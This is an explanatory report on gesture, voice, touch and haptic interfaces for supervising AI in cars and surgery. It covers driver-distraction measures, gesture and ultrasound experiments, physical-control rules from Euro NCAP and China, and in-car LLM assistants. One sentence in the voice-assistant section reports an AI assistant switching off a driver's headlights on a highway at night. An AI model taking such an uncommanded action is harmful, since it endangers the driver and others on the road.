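# Gesture, voice, touch and other non-screen interfaces to AI systems in medicine and vehicles: safety and reliability

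## What are these interfaces, and what does supervising an AI through them involve?

Non-screen interfaces let people operate and supervise machines by speaking, gesturing, touching or looking, and let the machines signal back through sound, vibration, force, or images laid over the scene in view. Carmakers and hospitals have reason to want them because a driver needs to keep looking at the road, and a surgeon's hands are sterile and usually busy. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now recognises ordinary speech and hand movements well enough to act on them. People also increasingly supervise AI, such as cars that steer themselves on some roads and software that flags a suspected bleed on a brain scan. The safety of a non-screen interface depends mostly on how much attention it draws away from the road or the patient, and on what happens when it makes a mistake.

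### A driver and a surgeon

A driver on a highway can use Super Cruise, the hands-free driving system of General Motors (GM). GM's *Super Cruise 101* describes how cameras, satellite positioning and precision maps let drivers take their hands off the wheel under specified conditions, while the car holds a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Apart from the road, the driver mainly sees a light bar on the steering wheel. According to OnStar, GM's connected-services business, solid green means the driver can let go, and pulsing blue means the driver is steering. Flashing green is a first alert to look at the road, and flashing red means the driver must take the wheel immediately.

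Along with the red light, the driver hears beeps or feels the seat vibrate, depending on a setting. GM TechLink, the company's publication for service technicians, describes two motors in the seat cushion that vibrate on the left, on the right or together, according to the alert. The driver may also hear voice prompts, but the driver's own speech goes to a separate assistant for calls, music and navigation, not to the steering system. GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable* explains that an infrared camera on the steering column continuously films the driver, and that software uses the images to estimate whether the driver is attentive.

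A surgeon using a da Vinci, the most common surgical robot, sits at a console a few metres from the operating table and looks into a viewer that shows a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. The surgeon holds a controller in each hand, and the instruments inside the patient copy the hands' movements on a smaller scale. Pedals switch the controllers to moving the camera, or send current through an instrument to seal tissue. The surgeon hears the machine's tones and, through a speaker, colleagues' voices. Most of what the surgeon says is meant for those colleagues, such as a request to change an instrument or for more suction. The surgeon can feel the controllers, but on most machines now in hospitals can feel almost nothing of the tissue. If the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, a sensor detects this and the instruments stop following the hands.

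The robot in the second scene uses little or no AI. It copies the surgeon's movements and makes no decisions, so the surgeon, unlike the driver, is operating the machine rather than supervising it. Much of the evidence on touch and force in surgery comes from robots like this, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

### Channels, and where the AI sits

A channel, or modality, is one route between person and machine. *Multimodal Interaction, Interfaces, and Communication* (Dritsas, Trigka and colleagues, 2025) lists speech, gesture, touch and gaze as typical channels. An interface that uses two or more is multimodal. It helps to consider input and output separately, because a channel that works well for giving commands to the system can be a poor one for receiving warnings from it.

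| Direction | Channel | What it looks like in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Speech | Asking the car for a route, or an operating-room display for the next scan |
| Input | Gesture | A hand movement in the air that a camera picks up |
| Input | Gaze | Looking at an object to indicate which one a command refers to |
| Input | Touch | Pressing a button or pedal, turning a wheel, moving a controller |
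| Output | Sound | Beeps, tones, spoken prompts |
| Output | Vibration (vibrotactile) | A buzzing seat, steering wheel or wristband |
| Output | Force | Resistance in a steering wheel; force feedback, which reproduces at the hand the force a remote instrument meets |
| Output | Mid-air haptics | Focused ultrasound that produces a feeling of touch on an empty hand |
| Output | Overlaid images | Navigation arrows on a windscreen, a scan laid over the surgeon's view |

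"Haptic" describes anything that works through the sense of touch. Some products combine several kinds of input. BMW Natural Interaction, first shown in 2019 according to *Design of Automotive HMI* (2025), merges speech, hand movement and gaze into a single command.

AI can have three roles in such a system. It can interpret the person's input, as a speech recogniser does, be the system under supervision, as with the software that steers the car, or monitor the person, as with the camera on the steering column. A car with Super Cruise and a voice assistant has AI in all three roles. Errors in each role have different consequences. When AI misinterprets an input, the person usually finds out quickly because the wrong thing happens. When the supervised AI errs, someone has to be watching to notice, and overreliance (depending on the system more than its performance warrants) makes it less likely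 that anyone is. When the monitoring AI errs, an inattentive person gets no warning, or an attentive person gets an unnecessary one.

The term "AI" is loosely defined. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) define an AI system as any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component, which would include a car whose only AI is its speech recogniser. In the research they reviewed, AI's most common role was to assist a person's decision. A self-steering car is less typical because it acts first and leaves the person to intervene.

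### The supervision loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of AI as a control loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes and then monitors the result. One of its examples is a radiologist using software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist notices a false mark, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. A driver whose car is heading for a closed lane goes through the same steps, but in seconds.

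Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for noticing and understanding a problem: the information has to be available, and the person has to be able to detect it and has to interpret it correctly. Changing the channel mainly helps with detection. A vibrating seat can reach a driver who is looking at a phone, but it conveys very little about what is wrong, so the driver still has to look up and work that out. To act, the person also needs the skill and authority to intervene, and there must be a workable intervention in the time left. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the person needs self-control, which fatigue or drink removes, and the motivation to do the job properly, neither of which an alert can supply.

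Human-factors researchers call much of this situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. A meta-analysis by Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Automation tends to erode it. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. *The Out-of-the-Loop Concept* (2019) classifies drivers by whether they physically control the car and how closely they monitor the situation. A driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does neither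 is out of the loop.

How much of this loop the driver handles depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a professional body that writes engineering standards.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
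| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and supervises |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car signals |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided | Need not respond |
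| 5, full automation | The same, on any road and in any conditions a typical driver could manage | Need not respond |

Levels 2 and 3 matter most for interfaces because safety at both can depend on a person getting a message in time. At Level 2 the system can recognise and respond to only some road events, so the driver has to handle the rest. At Level 3 the car signals when the driver must resume control. This signal, called a takeover request, is supposed to come early enough for the driver to respond properly. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system, and GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* states that drivers must act as its supervisor.

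SAE International assigns the levels by role, so a driver who stops watching at Level 2 is still the driver. According to its public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), this is true "even if your feet are off the pedals". The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so the driver's duties change when a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 features switches between them.

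The numbering can mislead. Gaube and colleagues rank taking over on request as an easier oversight task than spotting errors unprompted. By that ranking, Level 2 demands more of the person than Level 3, although it sounds less advanced. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between how clear the scale is and how well its users understand it, but they also concluded that a clearly better scale is hard to propose.

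### Why a second sense helps, and why it only helps so much

The case for moving information from a screen to the ear or the skin rests largely on multiple resource theory. An influential model of the early 1970s, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, treated attention mainly as one general pool of mental effort. That left some results unexplained, because certain pairs of tasks interfere with each other far more than their difficulty would suggest. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, a 2008 account by the psychologist who developed the theory, divides the pool along four dimensions:

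- Stage of processing: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response.
- Code: spatial material uses different resources from verbal material.
- Modality: hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- Visual channel: focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, differs from ambient vision, which spans the whole visual field and tracks orientation and movement. Ambient vision is what lets a driver glance down and still stay in lane.

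The theory predicts that two tasks will interfere more when they share more of these resources. Wickens gives a simple way to score this. Each task gets 0, 1 or 2 points for difficulty, and the pair gets one more point for each dimension on which the tasks make the same demand, so total interference runs from 0 to 8. Suppose that driving in traffic counts as difficult (2) and taking in a street address as easy (1). Reading the address on a dashboard screen shares the perceptual stage, the visual modality and focal vision with driving, so the total is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Hearing the address shares only the perceptual stage, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. These scores only illustrate the general result, which is that speech interferes with driving less than a screen does but still interferes somewhat.

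Wickens and William Horrey tested a version of the formula against data from a driving simulator. Drivers drove on three kinds of road while doing an extra task presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower display. Across the nine combinations, the formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the extra task impaired responses to unexpected hazards, and 92% of the variation in how well drivers did the extra task itself. It predicted lane keeping badly, partly because this version left out ambient vision and partly because drivers protected their lane position at the expense of other things. The fits are impressive, but matching nine averages from one simulator is a fairly easy test. Wickens also stresses that the formula ranks designs against each other and can't show whether any of them is safe enough.

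Hearing and seeing still compete, partly because they share some perceptual resources. More importantly, in this model the split between them applies only to perception. Understanding a spoken question and working out an answer take the same mental resources as a question on a screen, and they compete with any thinking that the road requires. Choosing a response seems to be a particular bottleneck, and some psychologists hold that people can do it for only one task at a time. Sounds also tend to seize attention even at bad moments, which is useful in an alarm but a nuisance in a phone call.

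The 2008 model did not include touch, which Wickens listed as something still to be added. The common argument that vibration uses a "free" channel therefore extends the theory beyond those simulator data.

### Measuring distraction

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines distraction as the diversion of a driver's attention from activities critical for safe driving to a competing activity. Researchers usually divide it into visual distraction (eyes off the road), manual distraction (hands off the controls) and cognitive distraction (mind off the driving). Typing an address into a touchscreen involves all three, while a hands-free conversation causes mostly cognitive distraction.

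Visual distraction is the easiest to measure. An eye tracker, or a person reviewing video of the driver's face, times each glance away from the road. Under NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, a glance lasts from the moment the gaze starts moving towards the target until it starts moving away. The sum of these glances during a task is the eyes-off-road time. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 61 metres during a two-second glance and about 367 metres during six of them.

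The guidelines turn these measures into a pass mark. Twenty-four people, spread evenly over four age groups and half of them women, each do the task once in a simulator while following another car at 50 mph (80 km/h). NHTSA recommends that carmakers block the task while the car is moving unless at least 21 of the 24 meet each of these limits:

- no more than 15% of glances away from the road, rounded up to a whole glance, last longer than 2.0 seconds;
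- the average glance lasts 2.0 seconds or less;
- all the glances together last 12.0 seconds or less.

An alternative test uses goggles that alternate between 1.5 seconds open and 1.5 seconds closed. The task passes if at least 21 of 24 people finish it in an average of 12.0 seconds or less of open time over several tries.

The U.S. Department of Transportation summarised these voluntary limits as two seconds at a time and twelve in total, which is stricter than the actual test. The test allows 15% of glances to exceed two seconds. For seven glances, that comes to 1.05, which rounds up to two, so a driver can look away for longer than two seconds twice and still pass. The simulated road is also undemanding, since it is flat and straight during the measurements and the car ahead never changes speed. The twelve-second limit is based on radio tuning. Radio World reported that NHTSA had timed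 drivers tuning the radios of five vehicles and found between 8 and 15.8 seconds of eyes-off-road time. The limit is therefore closer to a "no worse than a radio" standard than to a point where crash risk is known to jump.

There is no comparably standard number for manual distraction. NHTSA's main rule is that a driver should be able to operate any device with one hand on the wheel. Otherwise, researchers look at how steering gets worse.

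Cognitive distraction leaves the eyes on the road, so glance measures mostly fail to detect it. A driver deep in conversation can look straight at a braking car and respond late, or fail to notice it at all (inattentional blindness). The usual test is the detection response task, defined in the international standard ISO 17488. Every three to five seconds a small light comes on or a motor buzzes against the skin, and the driver presses a button strapped to a finger. Slower presses and more missed signals indicate a heavier mental load. Because the test measures spare capacity, it can show that something is using up the driver's attention, but not what. NHTSA's guidelines set no limit for this test and exclude the spoken and heard parts of an interface, so a voice assistant can meet all the limits above and still be demanding to talk to.

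Experiments may report results in different units, such as milliseconds or percentages, so reviewers who combine them often convert each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### How the interface itself fails

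A missed command is an intended input that the system fails to recognise, as when a surgeon asks for the next scan and nothing happens. A false activation is an action that nobody commanded. For example, a driver waves a hand in conversation and the music gets louder. The system can also mistake one command for another, and dial Hanna when the driver asked for Anna.

Designers can trade missed commands against false activations. A recogniser typically scores how well an input matches each command and acts only when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false activations but increases missed commands. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a system balances the two, and it can sound better than it is. If a system recognises 95% of commands, a surgeon who gives forty during an operation should expect to repeat about two of them. How much error is tolerable depends on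 the command, because repeating a request for a scan is annoying, while one unwanted movement of an instrument could injure someone.

AI that monitors the person makes the same kind of errors. A service bulletin from GM (2025) describes cars whose camera may not get a clear view of the driver's face. In these cars, Super Cruise switches on for a few seconds, flashes a green light as if the driver had looked away, then flashes a red light and returns steering to the driver.

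A late response is a correct action that comes too slowly. NHTSA recommends that a device respond within 0.25 seconds, and that it show clearly that it is working if the response takes more than 2 seconds. Without that indication, people tend to repeat the command, which may undo the original or trigger something else.

In mode confusion, the system works as designed, but the person is mistaken about which state it is in. On the surgeon's console, the same hand movement shifts either an instrument or the camera, depending on a pedal. After steering into a new lane in Super Cruise, a driver has to hold the wheel steady until the light turns from blue to green. If the driver lets go while it is still blue, nobody may be steering the car. Sound and vibration are weak protection against this confusion. They mark a change well, but then they stop, while a light stays on for the driver to check.

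A control can also pass NHTSA's distraction tests despite errors of all these kinds. When a participant has to backtrack or delete an input, NHTSA counts an error, excludes that person's glance data and recruits a replacement. A task fails for errors alone only if they occur in more than half of the trials. So a control that causes errors for a third of its users could still pass, based only on the glances of people who used it without error.

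## Do gestures and physical controls keep a driver's eyes on the road?

Physical buttons and knobs let a driver find and use a control by feel, which is the main reason safety bodies now want them back in cars. In simulators, drivers using mid-air gestures still looked away from the road during most tasks, even though the gestures can in principle be made without looking. Adding focused ultrasound, which the driver can feel on the hand, helped with some tasks more than others. Unlike buttons and touchscreens, which need no AI, gesture control uses it to interpret the driver's movements.

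### Finding a control by feel

In *Feel the Noise*, Large, Harrington and colleagues explain why drivers have to look at touchscreens. The finger has to land on a precise spot, but the glass feels the same everywhere, so the driver has to watch their hand. Bumps and cornering make the target harder to hit, and older drivers may have more trouble. A knob has a shape and a fixed position that the driver can learn. They can reach for it, confirm by touch that it is the right one, and feel each click while looking ahead. But they still have to look away from the road if they need to read the result, such as a list of radio stations.

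Menus add to the problem. heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* describes functions disappearing into submenus, where the driver has to search for them. It also reports that the average operability grade given by ADAC, the German automobile association, worsened from 2.3 in 2019 to 2.6 in 2022 and 2.7 in 2025 (higher is worse). These grades don't measure glances, but the trend is consistent with functions becoming harder to find.

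Large and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that touchscreens may suit simple menu choices better than some physical devices do, and that some drivers strongly prefer them. Drivers can also look at a lit screen when they don't need to. In *Exploring the Use of Mid-Air Ultrasonic Feedback to Enhance Automotive User Interfaces*, Harrington, Large and colleagues point out that some drivers are inclined to take long glances whatever the task requires.

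### How a car reads a gesture

A gesture system has to find the hand, follow it, and determine whether a movement is a command. The experiments below all used the Leap Motion, a small sensor with two infrared cameras and three infrared lights. Its machine-vision software estimates where the palm is, which way it faces and what shape the hand makes. A classifier then checks the movement against a definition of each gesture.

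Gestures are hard to define for a sensor, as Shakeri found in a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Multimodal Feedback for Mid-Air Gestures When Driving* (2019). The sensor's standard software treated a long, straight finger movement as a swipe. A swipe could be as short as 150 milliseconds, so if the camera briefly lost the hand and found it again, one swipe could register as two. Shakeri changed the software to follow the whole hand and accept only one swipe per half second, and later to ignore everything except sideways movement, but swipes stayed unreliable. One reason is that the driver has to bring the hand back before swiping again, and in the small space above the gear stick the return movement looks like a swipe in the other direction.

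Designers can reduce false activations by making the driver hold a pose before the system responds, but this slows every command. Brown, Large and colleagues, in *Augmenting Automotive Gesture Infotainment Interfaces through Mid-Air Haptic Icon Design*, judged the delay unacceptable in a car and had drivers start with a grabbing movement instead. However, the system could mistake gripping the steering wheel for that movement.

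### How ultrasound produces touch

A bare gesture gives the driver nothing to feel, so it is hard to tell whether the hand is in the right place or whether the car has responded. Mid-air haptics tries to fix this. The Nottingham and Glasgow researchers both used a flat board made by the company Ultrahaptics, with 196 small ultrasonic transducers in a 14-by-14 grid. It works in four steps:

1. Each transducer emits sound at 40 kHz, well above human hearing.
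2. The electronics shift the timing of each transducer slightly, so that all the waves reach one point in the air together and reinforce each other.
3. When the sound reflects off the skin at that point, it pushes on the skin very slightly.
4. The system varies the strength of the push 200 times a second, a rate of vibration that receptors in the skin can detect.

People describe the sensation as a gentle, pressurised airflow on the palm. The smallest spot is about 8 millimetres across, or one wavelength of the sound. Several spots together can outline a shape, for example by marking the four corners of a square button. The system uses a hand-tracking camera to aim the spots, so a lag in the tracking also delays the touch.

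### The Nottingham experiment

Researchers at the University of Nottingham compared gestures with a touchscreen in a single experiment. They reported it in two papers, in 2018 and 2019, so the papers don't independently confirm each other. Forty-eight experienced drivers, aged 23 to 70, sat in an Audi TT in front of a curved screen and followed a car along a simulated motorway at 65 to 75 mph (105 to 120 km/h). Each person drove four times, once each with the touchscreen alone, the touchscreen plus ultrasound, gestures alone, and gestures plus ultrasound, in varying order.

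On every drive, a recorded voice asked for 18 button presses and 20 slider adjustments. To press a button, the driver picked one of two to four numbered items by touching it on the screen or by moving an open hand to its spot in the air and pushing down. To adjust a slider, the driver changed a value by up to five steps, either by dragging a pointer on the screen or by moving an open hand sideways and then making a fist. In the gesture drives with ultrasound, drivers felt a patch in the air where the button was and a pulse for each step of the slider. In the touchscreen drives, the ultrasound was meant to guide the hand towards the screen. Eye-tracking glasses recorded every glance, and nobody told the drivers to avoid looking.

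Harrington and colleagues found that drivers selected buttons faster and more accurately with a touchscreen than with gestures. They also spent less time looking away from the road and made fewer glances longer than two seconds. Adding ultrasound feedback to gestures reduced how much drivers looked away. Adding it to the touchscreen improved accuracy but made drivers look away more, perhaps because it was poorly integrated. The ultrasound lagged, so drivers may have finished some selections before they felt anything.

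Large and colleagues found a split behind these averages when they counted the glances each task took. With gestures and ultrasound, drivers completed about a quarter of button presses without looking, which almost never happened on the touchscreen. But another quarter took two or more glances, compared with about one in twenty on the touchscreen.

| Interface | Buttons: no glance | Buttons: two or more glances | Sliders: no glance | Sliders: two or more glances |
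| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touchscreen | 1% | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| Touchscreen and ultrasound | 2% | 5% | 0% | 46% |
| Gestures | 13% | 26% | 1% | 39% |
| Gestures and ultrasound | 26% | 25% | 11% | 31% |

For sliders, gestures with ultrasound did best. Drivers made fewer glances with gestures than with the touchscreen, overshot the target less often and finished the adjustment faster once they had started. Ultrasound also shortened the average glance. However, drivers took longer to begin a gesture because they first had to position their hand carefully over the sensor. The share of correct settings did not differ significantly between touchscreen and gestures, and total time looking away from the road did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

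No interface was clearly better for steering. Drivers wandered more in their lane with plain gestures than with the plain touchscreen, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. Some of the published statistics also look wrong. The lane-position test has an F value of 407 (F compares the variation between conditions with background variation), which would normally mean a very large effect, yet no two conditions differed reliably. The F values for slider overshoots are also extreme (203 and 1,848), so the overshoot result calls for some caution.

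Drivers rated gestures with ultrasound as the least work overall. They preferred this combination by a wide margin for sliders, but preferred the plain touchscreen for buttons.

One author, Orestis Georgiou, worked for Ultrahaptics, which helped develop the gestures and sensations. The results therefore need independent replication, although both papers report plainly that the touchscreen did better for buttons. Other limitations could have favored either interface. The screen stayed on during the gesture drives and may have attracted unnecessary glances. The simulator didn't move, so drivers never had to hit a touchscreen target or hold a hand steady in the air on a bumpy road. The Audi's small cabin also put the screen within easy reach.

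The experiment included no knobs or physical buttons, which is a bigger gap for anyone choosing controls for a real car. Changing the volume is a slider task, and the obvious alternative to a gesture for that task is a knob.

In later work at Nottingham, Brown and colleagues designed 16 patterns of sensation, each with a meaning, such as a pulsing bar on the thumb for "ice", and tested them on 25 people sitting at a desk. On average, people matched a pattern to its picture 66% of the time, compared with 6% expected from guessing. Scores for individual patterns ranged from 28% to 100%. An average error rate of about one in three is poor for a system meant for drivers, especially since the participants had nothing else to do. The researchers then reduced the system to three functions for a simulator study. In the preliminary results, drivers could select a function without taking their eyes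 off the road.

### Telling the driver that a gesture worked

Shakeri's experiments tested ways to show the driver which gesture the car has recognized. If the confirmation appears on the central screen, the driver has to look at it, so using a gesture does little to keep their eyes on the road. Shakeri compared the screen with sounds, a strip of lights along the dashboard at the edge of the driver's vision, and small pins in the steering wheel that press into the palm.

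In the first comparison, 19 people kept to the middle lane of a simulated motorway while swiping, circling a finger or making a V sign. They looked away most when the feedback came from the screen. Sound, lights and pins each reduced this significantly, and sound worked best overall. Drivers performed 73% of gestures correctly with sound, 75% with the screen, 67% with lights and 61% with pins. The screen had an advantage in gesture accuracy because it showed a running total, while drivers had to count their own gestures with the other kinds of feedback. Lane keeping was better with sound than with the screen or the lights.

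The choice of gesture mattered more than the feedback. Drivers got the V sign right 96% of the time but a rightward swipe only 44%. Repeated movements also kept their eyes off the road longer than the V sign did, which suggests an in-car gesture should be a single, short pose.

A second experiment tested pairs of feedback types with 18 people. They looked away most with pins and the screen, followed by sound and the screen. Sound with lights and pins with lights were both clearly better than sound with the screen, but sound with pins was not reliably different. In a later test, 19 people also had to change lanes, and all three pairs without the screen reduced eyes-off-road time compared with sound and the screen. Nine of the 19 still liked sound with the screen best, perhaps because it was familiar.

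In that third experiment, when instructions to gesture and to change lanes came at the same time, drivers started the gesture first in 18% of cases, which is a concern for any secondary control.

In the last experiment, 17 people performed only 21% of gestures correctly with ultrasound alone, against 51% with the screen and 53% with ultrasound and sound together. Each gesture had its own ultrasound pattern, and drivers struggled to tell the patterns apart. One was "never really sure" whether a pulse confirmed a gesture or meant that the system was ready. Ultrasound probably worked better in Nottingham because it only had to mark a place or a step there. Shakeri also reports a statistical test that found no significant effect of feedback on success, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 30 percentage points between ultrasound alone and the screen.

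The evidence against putting feedback on the screen is fairly consistent across these experiments, but moving it elsewhere reduces glance time only slightly. In the second experiment, the average glance was about 0.8 seconds per gesture, well below the two-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines. Shakeri recruited participants through a student forum and measured gaze with a webcam and a classifier that was right about 92% of the time. The system also responded only to the type of gesture participants had just been prompted to make, which removed many of the false activations a real driver would experience. Success rates in ordinary driving could easily be lower.

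### Why BMW gave up on gestures

BMW unveiled gesture control in 2015 for its 7 Series. Drivers could circle a finger to change the volume or flick a hand to skip a song. In January 2025 the company announced it was dropping the feature. Holderith (2025), in *BMW Is Killing Off That Weird Feature You Never Used*, relays two reasons from the website BMW Blog: few drivers used it, and BMW thinks AI has improved its voice control enough to make gestures unnecessary.

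Neither reason concerns safety, and the announcement came with no reported data on glances or crashes. Drivers may have rarely used the feature because recognition was poor, because they found it distracting, or because they didn't know about it. Holderith leans towards the last explanation, since nothing in the car indicates that the feature exists, and adds that a button does these jobs better. The decision suggests that any safety benefit was small in practice, because few drivers used the control.

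Holderith describes BMW's new cars as having very few buttons, a touch-sensitive steering wheel and a display across the base of the windscreen. The company has mostly replaced gesture recognition with voice recognition, so AI still interprets the driver's commands. Talking to a car also takes mental effort.

### What Euro NCAP now rewards

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, began scoring ordinary controls in January 2026. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 30 points, of which 25 are for monitoring the driver and five for the controls. Half of those five points cover driving functions and half cover comfort and entertainment. The type of control required depends on the function:

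| Acceptable control | Main functions |
| --- | --- |
| Physical control in the expected place | Indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call, horn, manual wipers and washers, full beam, setting the cruise-control speed |
| Physical control, or a touch control that is always available | Front demister, door mirrors, fog lights, switching driver assistance on or off, volume, skipping a track, answering calls, temperature, fan speed, windows, door locks, seat position |
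| Either of the above, or a touch menu of at most two steps | Dipped headlights, rear demister, audio source, air recirculation, seat and steering-wheel heating |
| Voice, with another control as a fallback | Choosing a named radio station, artist, song or genre; calling a contact; navigating to an address, a saved place or a point of interest |

Euro NCAP requires a physical control to move mechanically, let the driver find it by touch with little or no looking, and give a feeling of movement when it operates. It may accept a control without moving parts if the control meets the other requirements and always responds, including to cold, wet or gloved fingers. Touchscreen targets must be at least 10 by 10 millimetres, normally with 4 millimetres between them. Euro NCAP does not include mid-air gestures in its list of input types.

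Direct voice input earns credit mainly for tasks that would otherwise require typing or scrolling, and it is one of several acceptable ways to end navigation. Wherever voice input earns credit, the car must also offer another way to do the same task and a dedicated button for starting a voice command. A driver whose accent the system fails to recognise can then still set a destination, although they may well have to use the touchscreen.

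Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) tests voice control under fairly easy conditions. A native speaker reads seven phrases in a natural voice and accent, with the car online. Testers examine the controls with the car stationary unless a function requires driving. This tests whether the system recognises normal phrasing, but not how well it works in motorway noise or when the connection drops.

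NHTSA times drivers' glances, whereas Euro NCAP's testers inspect the type, position and size of each control and infer that a good design will need less looking. Inspection is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can't show whether drivers still look at an approved control for too long.

The penalties are modest too. A car has to pass every task in a group to earn that group's points, but the group containing the wipers, demisters and mirrors is worth only half a point out of 30. A carmaker that moved the manual wiper control to a touchscreen would lose that half point and could still sell the car.

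### China's physical-control standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans to require physical controls through a mandatory national standard on vehicle controls, symbols and warning lights. According to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026), the standard covers all newly manufactured vehicles and requires dedicated physical controls for 19 functions, including indicators, hazard lights, wipers and gear selection.

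heise online adds the horn, driver assistance, windscreen heating, windows and the emergency call, along with a shutdown button for electric cars. The controls must be at least one centimetre in size. On windows and windscreen heating, China would be stricter than Euro NCAP, which also accepts touch controls for both.

Press reports agree on 2027 as the starting year, and several name July, but they disagree on whether the standard is final. In July 2026, Haberler's *Çin, kritik araç fonksiyonlarında fiziksel düğme zorunluluğu getiriyor* (2026) described it as a firm requirement from 1 July 2027. In August, The Irish Times' *Touchscreen controls in cars are out, and physical buttons are back* (2026) also treated it as settled. Five days later, Internet Info Agency called it a draft open for public comment. In mid-September, CHIP Online's *Çin'den otomobiller için yeni kural* (2026) still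 described China as preparing the rule. The standard was most likely still a draft at that point, with July 2027 as the intended start.

A separate Chinese proposal covers the designs that replace buttons. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) reported in October that four government bodies want specific testing of virtual controls and new forms of human-machine interaction. From 1 January 2027, carmakers seeking approval for a new model would have to submit more technical detail on innovative designs, and the authorities would reject models with poor testing or false data. Carmakers would have until 1 July 2027 to supply the missing material for models already approved.

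## How much does talking to an AI assistant distract a driver?

In an on-road study funded by Google, drivers missed about 50% more test signals when talking to its Gemini Live assistant than when only following navigation. Hands-free phone calls had almost the same effect, and studies of everyday driving have not linked such calls to more crashes. Talking to an AI assistant therefore seems to add a moderate mental load, and drivers seem to look away from the road fairly little. But an assistant, unlike a caller, can operate the car, and in February 2026 one switched off a driver's headlights on a highway at night. In these systems, AI interprets the driver's speech, and in newer ones it also chooses which car functions to use.

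### From the spoken request to the reply

Mercedes-Benz introduced the first hands-free voice control for car phones in 1996, according to Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*. Most systems since then have expected drivers to memorise set commands. CARIAD's *AI that assists*, from Volkswagen's software company, describes a design that answers a specific question through a single function, such as a weather app. An assistant that uses a large language model (LLM) takes more steps:

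1. The driver starts the assistant with a wake word, a button or a tap on the screen, and says what they want.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. Some newer models process the audio directly and skip this step.
3. The model works out a reply. If the request needs information or an action, the model calls one of the car's functions, such as a route search or a window control, and uses the result. It may do this several times.
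4. A synthetic voice speaks the reply, and the driver can answer.

The driver has to phrase the request and say it aloud. Speaking interferes with driving more than listening does, according to research reviewed in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026). Listening still takes effort, especially if the driver has to remember several options. Errors add work because the driver has to notice the mistake, then reword the request or switch to the screen.

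Waiting for the assistant is a newer problem. In a prototype by researchers at BMW and two German universities, each step of a complex task averaged about five seconds. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) note in *What Are You Doing?* that people may take silence to mean that a voice system has failed.

Several carmakers have adopted language models. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) listed ChatGPT-based features in the Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen assistants and reported that BMW had announced an LLM for its own. Drivers can also use an assistant on their phone through Android Auto or Apple CarPlay, which show phone apps on the car's screen. In a survey of 151 people for *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, respondents strongly preferred these to carmakers' built-in systems.

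Drivers' requests are also becoming more complex. ABI Research's *Microsoft Tool Moves Deeper into the Mercedes Cockpit* describes a voice assistant from the supplier Cerence that gives drivers access to Teams, Outlook and OneNote. Dealing with work email by voice could occupy a driver for much longer than asking for a radio station.

### The older warnings

The best-known warnings about talking to cars predate LLMs. From 2013 to 2017, the psychologist David Strayer and colleagues ran a series of studies for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They found that hands-free voice systems could impose a high mental load, some of which persisted after the driver finished the task.

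Those studies tested phone assistants and built-in car voice systems of the time. In 2019 the group also compared CarPlay, Android Auto and five carmakers' own systems. Some of the load probably came from remembering the right command and repeating it when recognition failed. An LLM that understands ordinary speech could reduce that part of the load, but it can't remove the effort of holding a conversation. The demands of current assistants therefore need to be measured directly, because the older results are a poor guide to them.

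### Gemini Live on real roads

Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, on public roads around Bowie, Maryland. The route took about 72 minutes and avoided highways and heavy traffic, with a top speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). They recruited 32 drivers and excluded six, for reasons that included driving ability and equipment failure. They report a final group of 24, balanced by sex and age, which leaves two people unaccounted for. All the drivers were aged 18 to 60 and already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

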